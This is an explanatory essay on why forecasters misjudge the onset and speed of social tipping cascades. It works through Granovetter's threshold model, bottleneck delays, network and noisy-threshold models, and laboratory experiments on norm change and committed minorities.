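# Why People Misjudge the Speed of Social Tipping Cascades

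## What a social tipping cascade is and what it means to misjudge one

A social tipping cascade is a change in which each person who switches makes it easier for the next to switch, so a long stretch of stability can end within months or even days. Nepal's government fell in roughly this way in September 2025. Police killed 19 people on a Monday when they opened fire at protests against a social media ban and official corruption, and the prime minister resigned the next day after protesters had set fire to the homes of leading politicians, according to Michigan Public's *Nepal's prime minister resigns following violent protests against social media ban* (2025).

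Cascades also happen outside politics. Depositors run on a bank because other depositors are running, and workers deciding whether to strike count the colleagues who have already committed. Observers, including those whose job is to foresee such changes, often misjudge their speed in both directions. Some expect a change to take years when it takes days, while others predict a revolution that never happens. "Too slow" and "too fast" can each mean several things here, so it helps to define some terms.

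### Thresholds, tipping points and S-curves

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its usual form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so each person has some level of participation at which joining starts to seem worthwhile. A few people, whom Granovetter called instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot even if nobody else does. Others would join only after seeing 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd rioting. The same model applies to less dramatic decisions, and Granovetter's examples include adopting birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture.

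A person's threshold differs from their opinion because it depends on both what they want and what they stand to lose by acting. An employee who detests the management may still not strike until most of her colleagues do. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than teachers with it. This matters for forecasting because polls usually measure opinions, and thresholds can fall while opinions stay the same, for instance when the police stop making arrests.

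The tipping point is the level of participation beyond which a change feeds itself. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition in terms of feedback, where one unit of change must produce at least one further unit. Suppose ten people switch for reasons of their own, and each switch leads on average to half a switch more. The ten bring in five, the five bring in two or three, and the change stops at about twenty people. If each switch leads to nine-tenths of another, the change stops at about a hundred people. If each leads to eleven-tenths of another, it continues until few people are left to switch. The last two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the first three rounds bring ten, nine and eight new switches below the tipping point and ten, eleven and twelve above it.

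A cascade is a chain of switches in which each switch triggers others, and its onset is the moment the chain starts. The total number of switchers typically follows an S-curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling.

An employee letter at OpenAI shows the top of such a curve. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023, and by Monday employees were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. About 500 people signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, logged more than 650 signatures at 11:45 that morning, more than 700 at 2:11 in the afternoon and more than 737 at 6:58. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 employees had signed,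 according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The pace fell from roughly twenty new names an hour around midday to eight an hour later on, when few people were left to sign. But the counts do not prove that signing was contagious, because people who had all heard the same infuriating news that weekend might have signed just as quickly without seeing one another's names.

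### Other kinds of change

The same doubt arises with any fast change. A change is a cascade if later people switch because earlier people did, and would not have switched otherwise.

In steady growth, that dependence is missing or weak. If a town's residents replace their boilers only when the old ones break, a new kind of boiler will spread to a steady few per cent of homes each year, and a straight line drawn through the past few years will forecast the next few fairly well. But in a cascade, a line drawn before onset will forecast no change, and one drawn just after onset will forecast far too little.

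A change imposed from outside can be as sudden as any cascade, but it doesn't spread from person to person. When a new law bans a product, for example, everyone loses it on the same day. A legislature or ministry decides on such changes and often publishes the date, so forecasting them mostly means predicting what it will decide.

Real episodes mix the two. Nepal's government banned 26 platforms, according to International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025), and the protests that followed grew into a wider movement against corruption and nepotism. The protests flared up again even after the government restored the apps, as AFP reported in The Standard's *Nepal PM resigns after deadly protests sparked by social media ban* (2025). Their continuation after the ban ended is only weak evidence that the protests were feeding themselves, because Monday's killings had meanwhile given people a new and much stronger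 reason to come out.

Abrams and colleagues count a change as tipping only if it has feedback that amplifies it, a threshold at which a small push has a large effect, and persistence, meaning that the system does not drift back by itself. Smartphone adoption had the feedback and persistence but, in their judgement, no sharp threshold, so they exclude it. They also distinguish abruptness from speed, so knowing that a system can tip does not tell us how quickly it will change. The collapse of an ice sheet, for example, is abrupt compared with the time the ice took to build up, but it can still last for millennia.

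### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary of tipping comes from the history of segregation in the United States. In the 1950s white families were leaving city neighbourhoods as Black families moved in, and the political scientist Morton Grodzins described the pattern in *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957). White residents who put up with a few Black neighbours began to leave once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a critical level, which Grodzins called the "tip point". Property dealers already spoke of "tipping a building". The economist Thomas Schelling then modelled the process. In *Models of Segregation* (1969), he asked which distributions of racial tolerance would allow a stable mixture, and found that nothing special need happen at 20 per cent Black, the figure commonly quoted as the limit of white tolerance. Granovetter extended Schelling's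 thresholds to almost any yes-or-no decision that depends on what others do. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* also includes an earlier paper, from 1954, in which Herbert Simon asked whether a social scientist can correctly forecast an election when the forecast itself may sway voters. Simon concluded that this is possible, but that more than one forecast might be self-fulfilling.

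The phrase "tipping point" was rare in research until about 2000, when Malcolm Gladwell published a bestseller with that title, and climate scientists began using it a few years later, according to Making Science Public's *Tipping point* (2022).

Direct evidence that neighbourhoods tip came later than the models. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2007) searched US census data from 1970 to 2000 for a minority share just above which white population growth dropped sharply. They found one in most cities, ranging from 5 to 20 per cent. In Chicago in the 1970s it was about 5 per cent. Neighbourhoods below that level gained white residents, while those above it lost many. An earlier study by Easterly had used the same data and found no tipping, but it assumed that every city would tip at the same level. Card and colleagues argue that this assumption hid the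 sharp drops.

That disagreement should worry forecasters, because an analyst who expects the same tipping point in every city can miss them all, even if every city has one. Grodzins had already noticed that the tip point varied from place to place. Abrams and colleagues make a similar point about electric cars, whose adoption may tip even with few charging stations where petrol is expensive and subsidies are generous. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the tipping point in one case will hold in the next. Card and colleagues could learn a good deal about where neighbourhoods tipped but very little about how fast, because the census comes only once in ten years.

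### Four questions, four ways to be wrong

A forecaster who faces a possible cascade has four questions to answer.

1. Will it happen? Many don't. India's "Gen Z" protests of 2026 faltered, and Ullekh NP and Singh, in *Anatomy of a Stillborn Revolution*, argue that they never had a chance in a country without widespread economic discontent. That is an easier argument to make afterwards.
2. When will it start? A cascade may build up spontaneously, or a committed minority may set it off, as the chapter *Social tipping points* explains. Neither kind announces a date.
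3. How fast will it run? One workable measure is the time it takes to get from 10 to 90 per cent of its final size.
4. How far will it go? The OpenAI letter reached 97 per cent of the staff. Other cascades stop when they run into people whose thresholds are too high.

A forecaster can answer one of these questions well and another badly. The question of whether a cascade will happen also needs a deadline, because a prediction that a government will fall some day can never be proved wrong. Once there is a deadline, a mistake about timing can look like a mistake about whether the cascade would happen at all.

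Speed and onset are the easiest pair to confuse. Imagine that a payment app arrives in a market with 400 cash-only stalls. The more stalls accept it, the more shoppers carry it, and the more trade a stall loses by refusing. The manager predicts that stalls will begin to switch in month 3 and continue at an even pace for two years. Instead, no stall switches until month 18, and then all 400 switch within three months.

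| Month | Stalls with the app, as forecast | Stalls with the app, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | 150 | 0 |
| 18 | 250 | 0 |
| 21 | 300 | 400 |
| 27 | 400 | 400 |

The manager expected the onset fifteen months too early and the change itself to take eight times too long. Which of these errors an observer notices depends on when the observer looks. The forecast seems too optimistic at month 12 and too cautious at month 21. If the stalls had begun to switch at month 24, they would have finished at month 27, as the manager predicted. Anyone who scored the forecast by its finishing date would then have judged it correct, even though it was badly wrong about both onset and speed.

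So the claim that people underestimate cascades, or that they overestimate them, is incomplete until it comes with one of the four questions attached.

### Three explanations of a missed cascade

Suppose the manager had not expected the stalls to switch at all. There are three candidate explanations for the miss.

One explanation is biased judgement. The manager had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps by assuming that a market which had taken cash for thirty years would continue to, or by expecting ten more stalls to switch each month when each month's switchers were bringing in a larger group the next. If so, someone else with the same facts could have done better, and training or a simple model might have helped.

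Another cause is hidden information. Most of the stallholders had wanted the app for a year, but each kept quiet because they believed the others preferred cash. The manager reasoned well from what stallholders said in public, so better reasoning would not have helped much, but an anonymous survey might have. The economist Timur Kuran gave this kind of explanation for revolutions that surprised almost everyone.

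It may also have been impossible to predict when the change would happen. The manager might have known every stallholder's threshold and still been unable to name the month, because the change began by accident, when a thief took a popular trader's cash box and that trader switched to the app the next morning. Granovetter's model allows for this, since one crowd drawn at random from a city can end in a full riot and another in no riot, only because different people happened to turn up. A forecaster in this position can still give odds but would be wrong to claim to know the date, and being surprised by the change is not necessarily a mistake.

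The three explanations are compatible. For example, stallholders may hide their wishes from a manager who is also bad at estimating compound growth. The four questions may also have different explanations, so it makes sense to sort the evidence by explanation, separately for onset and speed. Even if nobody could have predicted in August 2025 that Nepal's protests would turn deadly on 8 September, someone might still have been able to tell that evening whether the government had months or hours left.

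## How thresholds produce a long delay and then a fast change

Whether a government falls in months or hours depends largely on the people who have not yet acted, and on how many others each of them needs to see act first. Granovetter's model calculates the outcome from these numbers, called thresholds. It can produce a long calm followed by a sudden collapse without anyone changing their mind, so it is a good starting point for explaining why people misjudge cascades.

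### One hundred people in a square

Suppose there are 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has moved from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

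No real crowd has exactly one person at each threshold, and gaps can stop a riot early. Each of Granovetter's random crowds consists of 100 people from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of such crowds contain no instigator. Another 14 per cent contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So more than half of the crowds produce either no rioters or one.

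An instigator is often not enough to produce a full riot. In *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, Fontanari (2026) analysed crowds with one guaranteed instigator and random thresholds for everyone else. For the riot to spread to the whole crowd, somebody must be willing to join when one person is active, somebody else when two are, and so on without a break. If all thresholds are equally likely, the chance that a crowd of 100 reaches a full riot is exactly one in a hundred.

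A cascade can reach everyone slowly. In the original crowd, each round adds one rioter, so participation rises in a straight line for 100 rounds. A crowd with one instigator and 99 people whose threshold is 1 would finish in two rounds. Both riots end with everyone taking part, so an observer could not infer their speed from their final size.

### The rule, and where it comes to rest

The general version needs two pieces of notation. Let r(t) be the share of people taking part after t rounds, and let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or less. F is the threshold distribution. If 60 per cent of a crowd is rioting now, then next round's rioters are exactly the people with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. Hence:

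r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Participation stops changing at an equilibrium, where F(r) = r. On a graph of F against r, equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. Wherever the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to take part than are doing so, and participation grows. Starting from zero, participation rises to the first equilibrium and stays there.

Whether an equilibrium survives a disturbance depends on the slope of F there, which is the number of further switches that each extra switch produces. As in the earlier example of ten people who switch, a disturbance fades if that number is below 1, which makes the equilibrium stable, and grows if it is above 1. A typical curve meets the diagonal three times, at a low stable level, at an unstable middle level (the tipping point) and at a high stable level.

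### A slightly wider spread

Granovetter next gave his 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. He held the average fixed and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around it. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. (Recomputing the curve puts the jump at about 12.22.)

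Widening the spread of thresholds puts more people at the low end, which raises the early part of the curve. Below the critical value, the curve dips under the diagonal at around six per cent, and the riot stops growing there. At the critical value, the low equilibrium and the tipping point merge where the curve just touches the diagonal. Above the critical value, both disappear, and the next equilibrium is near 100 per cent.

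Granovetter admitted that this has no obvious sociological explanation. A few people arriving or leaving could change the spread of thresholds that much, and nobody would think to blame a riot on so small a change. The crowd's average attitude, which is what most people would measure, stays the same.

Granovetter was mostly interested in whether a cascade happens and how far it goes, but the same curve also determines its timing.

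### How long the quiet lasts

Just past the critical value, the curve clears the diagonal by a sliver. Call the point of closest approach r*, and the gap at that point ε. On either side of r* the curve bends away from the diagonal roughly like a parabola, with a number a that measures how sharply it bends. The movement in each round is the height of the curve above the diagonal, so near r* it is:

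r(t+1) − r(t) ≈ ε + a(r − r*)²

At the narrowest point participation moves by only ε per round. To count the rounds needed to get through, treat time as continuous and add up 1/(ε + ax²) over all distances x from r*. The answer is approximately:

π/√(aε)

With a = 1, a gap of 0.01 takes about 31 rounds to pass and a gap of 0.0001 takes about 314. The wait depends on the square root of the gap because shrinking the gap also shortens the slow stretch. When the gap is a hundred times smaller, the steps at the narrowest point are a hundred times smaller, but the slow stretch is ten times shorter, so the wait grows only tenfold.

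This slow passage is also known outside sociology. Mathematicians call it a bottleneck or a "ghost", because an equilibrium that no longer exists still slows the system down. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) cites evidence of it in shallow lakes, neurons and cells. In *Two golden times in two-step contagion models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) found the same inverse square-root law for epidemics in which one exposure weakens a person and a later one infects them, and their simulations agreed with it. They call the quiet period a "golden time" because intervention is still easy then.

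The exact law depends on the curve being smooth. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) derives different powers for curves of other shapes. Since hardly anyone has measured a real threshold distribution near its tipping point, the figures of 31 and 314 are best taken as illustrations. For forecasting, it matters more that the wait becomes very long as the gap closes.

The table shows the result of applying the rule round by round when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.3. It assumes a population large enough for chance differences between people to average out.

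| Round | Share taking part (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 14.5 |
| 33 | 19.6 |
| 34 | 33 |
| 35 | 75 |
| 36 | 100 |

The formula also gives 36 rounds. Between rounds 10 and 20, participation rises by little more than one percentage point. An observer at round 20 who assumed that each later round would add as much as the latest one would expect to wait about 600 more rounds for 90 per cent participation, but the wait is only 16. Participation speeds up even though nobody in this population has changed their threshold or received any news.

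### Why the calm says little about the speed

In the model, a change that takes thirty rounds to reach a tenth of the population can still spread quickly afterwards. Reducing the standard deviation from 12.3 to 12.23 lengthens the whole process from about 36 rounds to about 114, but the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about six rounds in both cases. The length of the wait depends on the gap between the curve and the diagonal at the bottleneck, while the speed of the later rise depends on the gap higher up, which reflects the thresholds of different people.

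Identical quiet periods can also precede climbs of very different speeds. Two towns could have the same distribution of thresholds up to 10 per cent but differ above it. In one town, the remaining thresholds follow the bell curve, and the climb from 10 per cent to nearly everyone takes about six rounds. In the other, they are spread out so that the curve stays just two points above the diagonal. Each round then adds two points, and the climb takes 45 rounds. Even a perfect record of the quiet period would not help an observer tell the towns apart, because nobody with a high threshold has yet had any reason to reveal it.

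It is also hard to tell whether participation in a quiet population is still growing. With a standard deviation of 12.2, participation stops for good at between five and six per cent. With 12.3, it is still rising as it passes six per cent, by roughly an eighth of a percentage point per round. In a crowd of 100, that is about one new participant every eight rounds. Anyone counting participants would have trouble distinguishing this from no growth, and ordinary comings and goings would hide the difference completely.

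The model's formula counts rounds but doesn't give their length, which is the time people take to notice what others have done and respond. That might be a minute for a crowd in a square, or a year for farmers watching a neighbour's new crop. Faster communication can therefore shorten a cascade from weeks to hours even if every threshold stays the same. A forecaster who predicted the number of rounds correctly but took their length from an older case would still get the speed wrong.

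### Small errors about thresholds, large errors about dates

Even an improbably good survey of people's thresholds could fail to show when a cascade will happen, or whether it will happen at all. If a pollster got honest, exact answers from 1,000 people, and already knew the average threshold and the shape of the curve, the estimate of the standard deviation would still typically have a margin of error of about half a point either way. With a true value of 12.3, that is a range of about 11.8 to 12.8. At 11.8 the cascade never happens, at 12.8 it is over in 13 rounds, and at values in between it can happen much later. Distinguishing 12.23 from 12.3 with any confidence would take around 60,000 respondents.

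Near the tipping point, a small error in measuring thresholds leads to a very large error in predicting timing. Further away, the same error matters much less. If the standard deviation were 20, it would hardly matter whether the pollster had measured it as 19 or 21, since the cascade would be quick in any case. Timing is therefore hardest to predict for populations that have only just become able to tip. These may be the common case, if slow changes in conditions are what usually carry a society past the critical value.

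A long wait also gives thresholds time to change. Granovetter assumed that they usually stay fixed long enough for the group to reach an equilibrium, which is reasonable for a riot that lasts an evening but less so for a passage of 300 rounds. If the gap is 0.0001, a change in circumstances that deterred one person in ten thousand from joining at the critical level would close it.

Real thresholds are hard to measure because a threshold is a disposition to act, which may not show until the person acts. Respondents may not know their own thresholds, and Kuran's work on revolutions gives reasons why they might conceal them. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopted something, and he described a test by David Dozier (1977) that used records from 23 Korean villages. The records gave the month in which each woman first adopted family planning, if she did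 so between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how thresholds varied with women's characteristics, and then forecast the outcome in the other five.

When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model forecast worse than ordinary statistical methods. Once they explained a little more than half, it did far better, and many of its forecasts were almost perfect. But some of those characteristics could not have been known before the women adopted, as Granovetter warned, so the test is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can predict adoption in advance. The test also covered only how many women would adopt, and a village can reach the predicted number years before or after the predicted date.

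Even knowing a population's exact threshold distribution may not be enough to predict whether it tips. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, studied populations that begin with a substantial group of committed activists. For one symmetric, hump-shaped distribution of everyone else's thresholds, the critical size of this group is one-ninth of the population. At exactly that size, in very large populations, half of the cascades stall with about a quarter of people active and the other half reach everyone. The outcome depends only on who happened to be in the population, and at the critical point this randomness does not average out as the population grows. The result does not cover timing, but a forecaster who cannot tell whether a cascade will stall also cannot predict when it will take off.

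### What changes when people do not see everyone

Everybody in the square can see everybody else, and everybody counts equally. Granovetter knew this was unrealistic and tried giving friends extra weight. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would stay out of a riot if 48 people in a crowd of 100 had joined. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5 per cent, so she joins.

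In his simulations, friendship was more likely to stop a large riot than to start one. It rarely raised the total above five or ten in the crowd that had stopped at one rioter. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, it usually stopped the riot early, most often at a single rioter. Each person in that crowd had to join in order for the next to follow, so the riot could easily stall when some people paid more attention to those who hadn't joined.

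Duncan Watts extended the idea in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002). In his model, people respond only to their own contacts, and each person acts once a large enough fraction of those contacts has acted. Depending on the threshold and how many contacts people have, activating one randomly chosen person can set off a cascade across the whole network (summarised in *Simple model of fractal networks formed by self-organized critical dynamics*, 2018).

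More contacts can make cascades easier or harder. With a threshold of 18 per cent, a person with five contacts will act as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A person with six contacts needs two, because one in six is only about 17 per cent. Extra connections give a change more routes to spread, but they also surround each person with more people who have not switched. A forecaster who knows only that a society has become better connected cannot tell whether it has become easier to tip.

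Choi and colleagues measured how long cascades take in a network model of this kind. They used a threshold of 18 per cent, started with one per cent of people active, and set the average number of contacts at the critical value, about 9.19. The number of rounds a cascade took grew in proportion to population size raised to the power 0.263. A population ten thousand times larger would need only about eleven times as many rounds, so a country's size is a poor guide to how long its cascades should take.

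All of these models also assume that people watch what others do but do not talk about what they would be willing to do. Chwe, in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), let people tell their network neighbours their thresholds, and assumed that everyone reasons about what the others know and will do.

In the riot that stopped at one person, the crowd has an instigator and two people with a threshold of 2. Under Granovetter's rule, neither of the two ever joins, because each must first see two others rioting and sees only the instigator. If they know each other's thresholds, and each knows that the other knows, they can join at the same time. That gives each of them the two fellow rioters they need. With three people rioting, the person with threshold 3 joins, and the riot spreads to all 100.

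Chwe concluded that Schelling's and Granovetter's models are extremely sensitive to the thresholds of early movers largely because they assume communication never goes both ways. Chwe also found that strong ties are better for revolt when thresholds are low, and weak ties are better when thresholds are high. People who can talk safely may therefore skip the slow stretch altogether. The public record would then show a group appearing all at once, without a trickle of early participants beforehand. This is a reason to doubt that every cascade begins with the long, faint rise in the table.

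### People who do not quite follow their thresholds

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made the most direct criticism of fixed thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (*Sociological Science*). In Granovetter's model, a person whose threshold is 30 will certainly stay out at 29 and certainly join at 30. Real people are less exact, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of taking part that rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes their threshold, and they let people drop out again. In their model, behaviour differed from what fixed thresholds would produce about three per cent of the time on average.

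Adding a small random variation to people's thresholds made the outcome more predictable, contrary to what one would expect. The simulation drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from the bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With fixed thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the random variation, all of them reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, because a small group has larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might fill a gap by acting before their usual threshold is met.

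Their formula explains most of this. A person who sometimes acts early and sometimes late behaves as if their threshold were redrawn each round. In effect, this randomness adds a second spread, with a standard deviation of about 9, to the existing spread of 12.2. Together they produce a spread of about 15, well above the critical 12.22. The random variation therefore widens the gap at the bottleneck, which removes both the uncertainty and the long wait.

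That makes the result less paradoxical and shows that it depends on thresholds being redrawn independently each round. If someone who feels timid today will feel timid all week, their threshold is closer to a fixed one, and the cascade can still stall. The simulations do not address how much of people's inconsistency persists and how much varies independently from round to round, which is an empirical question.

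Random behaviour also matters in groups where too few people have low thresholds for a cascade to start. In simulations, Macy and Evtushenko found that a few people acting before their thresholds were met could start one anyway, which they call spontaneous instigation. They suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse, but the simulations show only that it is possible and include no evidence from either case.

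Spontaneous instigation produces a different kind of delay from the bottleneck. The group stays at a stable level, rather than creeping towards change, until enough people happen to act out of turn at the same time. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) shows that the average wait in a simple self-amplifying system of this kind grows exponentially with the cube of the distance between the stable level and the tipping point. Doubling that distance multiplies the exponent by eight, which can turn an average wait of about 3 time units into one of about 3,000.

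These are averages, and the cascade can start well before or after them. While conditions stay the same, the hazard rate (the chance that the cascade starts in a given period if it has not started yet) stays roughly constant. A society that has been quiet for ten years is therefore no more "due" for a cascade than one that has been quiet for a month. The best available forecast of onset is a probability per month or per year, and even this is very sensitive to a distance that nobody can measure well.

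## How predictable tipping is in experiments and from early warning signs

In a laboratory, researchers can set a group's distance from the tipping point rather than estimate it. They decide how much people earn by conforming and how much they would gain from a change, and they can repeat the experiment several times with the same setup. Forecasters who can't predict tipping under these conditions are unlikely to do better with a real country.

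### A norm that everyone had reason to leave

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period a computer paired the members at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Members then began to earn more from green, one by one in random order, until green was better for all of them. Anyone whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society choosing that other colour, so the first person to try green paid the most.

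In their model, a person's threshold depends on the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour (b), the maximum penalty for a mismatch (p), and the number of rounds by which the person believes their own switch will bring the change forward (γ):

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Setting γ to zero gives the tipping point, because beyond that level even people who think their own choice makes no difference gain by switching. If b is 40 per cent of p, the tipping point is 30 per cent, and anyone who expects to speed up the change by more than one and a half rounds is willing to go first. If b is only 14 per cent of p, the tipping point is 43 per cent, and only someone who expects to speed up the change by more than six rounds is willing to go first. With the spread of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about 55 per cent of people would go first when the tipping point is 30 per cent,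 but only about 1 per cent when it is 43 per cent. The model therefore predicts that change is almost certain when the tipping point is below about 35 per cent and quickly becomes very unlikely as the tipping point rises above that.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
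| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Bonus for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted whether 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions would change by the end, which is the 96 per cent that other researchers often quote. Half of the 24 changed, so a forecaster who made the same prediction every time would have scored 50 per cent. But a forecaster who knew only each society's condition, and predicted change in the two conditions with a low tipping point, would have got 22 right, so most of the model's success came from knowing roughly where the tipping point was. Andreoni and colleagues also estimated γ from the societies they were predicting, which inflates the score, although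 the model still did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the others. The score also doesn't measure how well the model predicted the period in which a society began to change.

An outside forecaster would have had much less information than the researchers, who had chosen the rewards and penalties themselves. The researchers also knew that everyone would eventually come to prefer green, roughly how quickly this would happen, and that nothing from outside would interfere. Nobody has such figures for people in a real society who are deciding whether to break a norm.

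In the other five conditions, knowing the exact tipping point was not enough to predict whether a society would change. All five had a tipping point of 43 per cent, at which every baseline society had stayed with blue, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed. The poll and the public information worked best, and they did so by giving people a reason to expect that others would move, without altering anyone's rewards. (The researchers' later article for VoxEU counts ten successes in these two conditions, where the working paper has nine.) Among the smaller societies, three changed and three did not, under identical rules. Someone who knew the rules but not the members could have done no better than give even odds.

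### Why groups stayed with blue

Not knowing what others preferred is a poor explanation for why some societies got stuck, because the researchers had told everyone how preferences would shift. Members of the baseline societies could work out that almost everybody had come to prefer green, yet the share choosing it never rose above 20 per cent. Each member gained by waiting for others to bear the cost of switching first.

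When members could set the penalties themselves, they made change even harder. Those who still preferred blue first chose high penalties for people who deviated. Members who preferred green then did the same, apparently to avoid the costs of a messy transition. People who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise the penalty for others. Faster feedback also discouraged attempts at change, since anyone who tried green quickly learned how few others had. An observer who knew only that nearly everyone wanted green would have predicted change in all of these societies, but most of them didn't change.

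Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, studied the delay more closely. They put 288 students into 24 groups of 12 and had them choose between X and Y for 20 periods, then repeat the game. Everyone began by preferring X, and members switched to preferring Y one at a time. Players earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group making the same choice if that choice matched their own preference. If it didn't, the multiplier was $3 in some groups and $6.43 in others. The higher multiplier strengthened the pull of conformity because players gave up less money when they went along with a majority they disagreed with.

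In the version where exactly one person changed preference each period, groups with a weak pull took six periods on average to reach 25 per cent choosing Y, and another four to reach 100 per cent. Groups with a strong pull took an average of 10.5 periods to reach 25 per cent, but only one more to reach 100 per cent. One group that never switched inflates the 10.5, and without it the average is about 8.4. The pattern was similar when preferences changed at random, though the difference in starting times was less certain. Two of the 24 groups, both with a strong pull, stayed with X throughout both games, long after every member preferred Y.

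So the groups that seemed most stable also changed fastest once they started. A strong pull towards the majority delays change while most people are choosing X and speeds it up once most are choosing Y. This goes further than Granovetter's model, in which a long calm can precede either a fast or a slow change. If conformity causes the delay, a forecaster should expect a late start and a quick finish. A forecaster who takes the late start as a sign of slow change will first predict the onset too early and then underestimate the speed.

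### A committed quarter

Change can also come from people who have no interest in conforming. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs and typed a name for a pictured face. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began insisting on a different one.

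In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the tipping point in this game probably lay between them.

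The researchers' model put the tipping point at a minority of about 24 per cent. The model assumes that people choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 encounters, and it correctly predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices. But the tipping point depends on how many encounters people remember. In the simulations described in Centola and colleagues' supplement, a minority of just over 10 per cent is enough if people remember only four encounters, but about 40 per cent is needed if they remember a hundred. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 per cent is enough.

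The measured tipping point also depends on how long one watches, and stopping earlier gives a higher figure. In the simulations, a minority of between 25 and 30 per cent did not always win everyone over within 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, but nearly always did within 100. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found a more extreme case in simulations where committed people move around a network. In many of their set-ups even a small minority eventually converted everyone, so the only thing left to predict was how long it would take, which depended most on how much the committed people moved.

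Centola and colleagues chose when their confederates would all begin to push for change at once, so they did not have to predict the onset. Real campaigners recruit gradually, and some of them give up. Knowing that 25 per cent would be enough does not help much with timing unless one also knows when a movement will reach that share.

### The same songs, different hits

All these experiments offered a group two options, or let one rival challenge an established choice. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands. In the experiment, known as the Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website, listened to whichever songs they liked, and could download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also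 see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

Every world began with the same songs, zero downloads and the same kind of visitor, but the worlds produced different hits. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In a second version, which ranked the songs by popularity and so made other people's choices more prominent, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, displayed download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity gradually became real.

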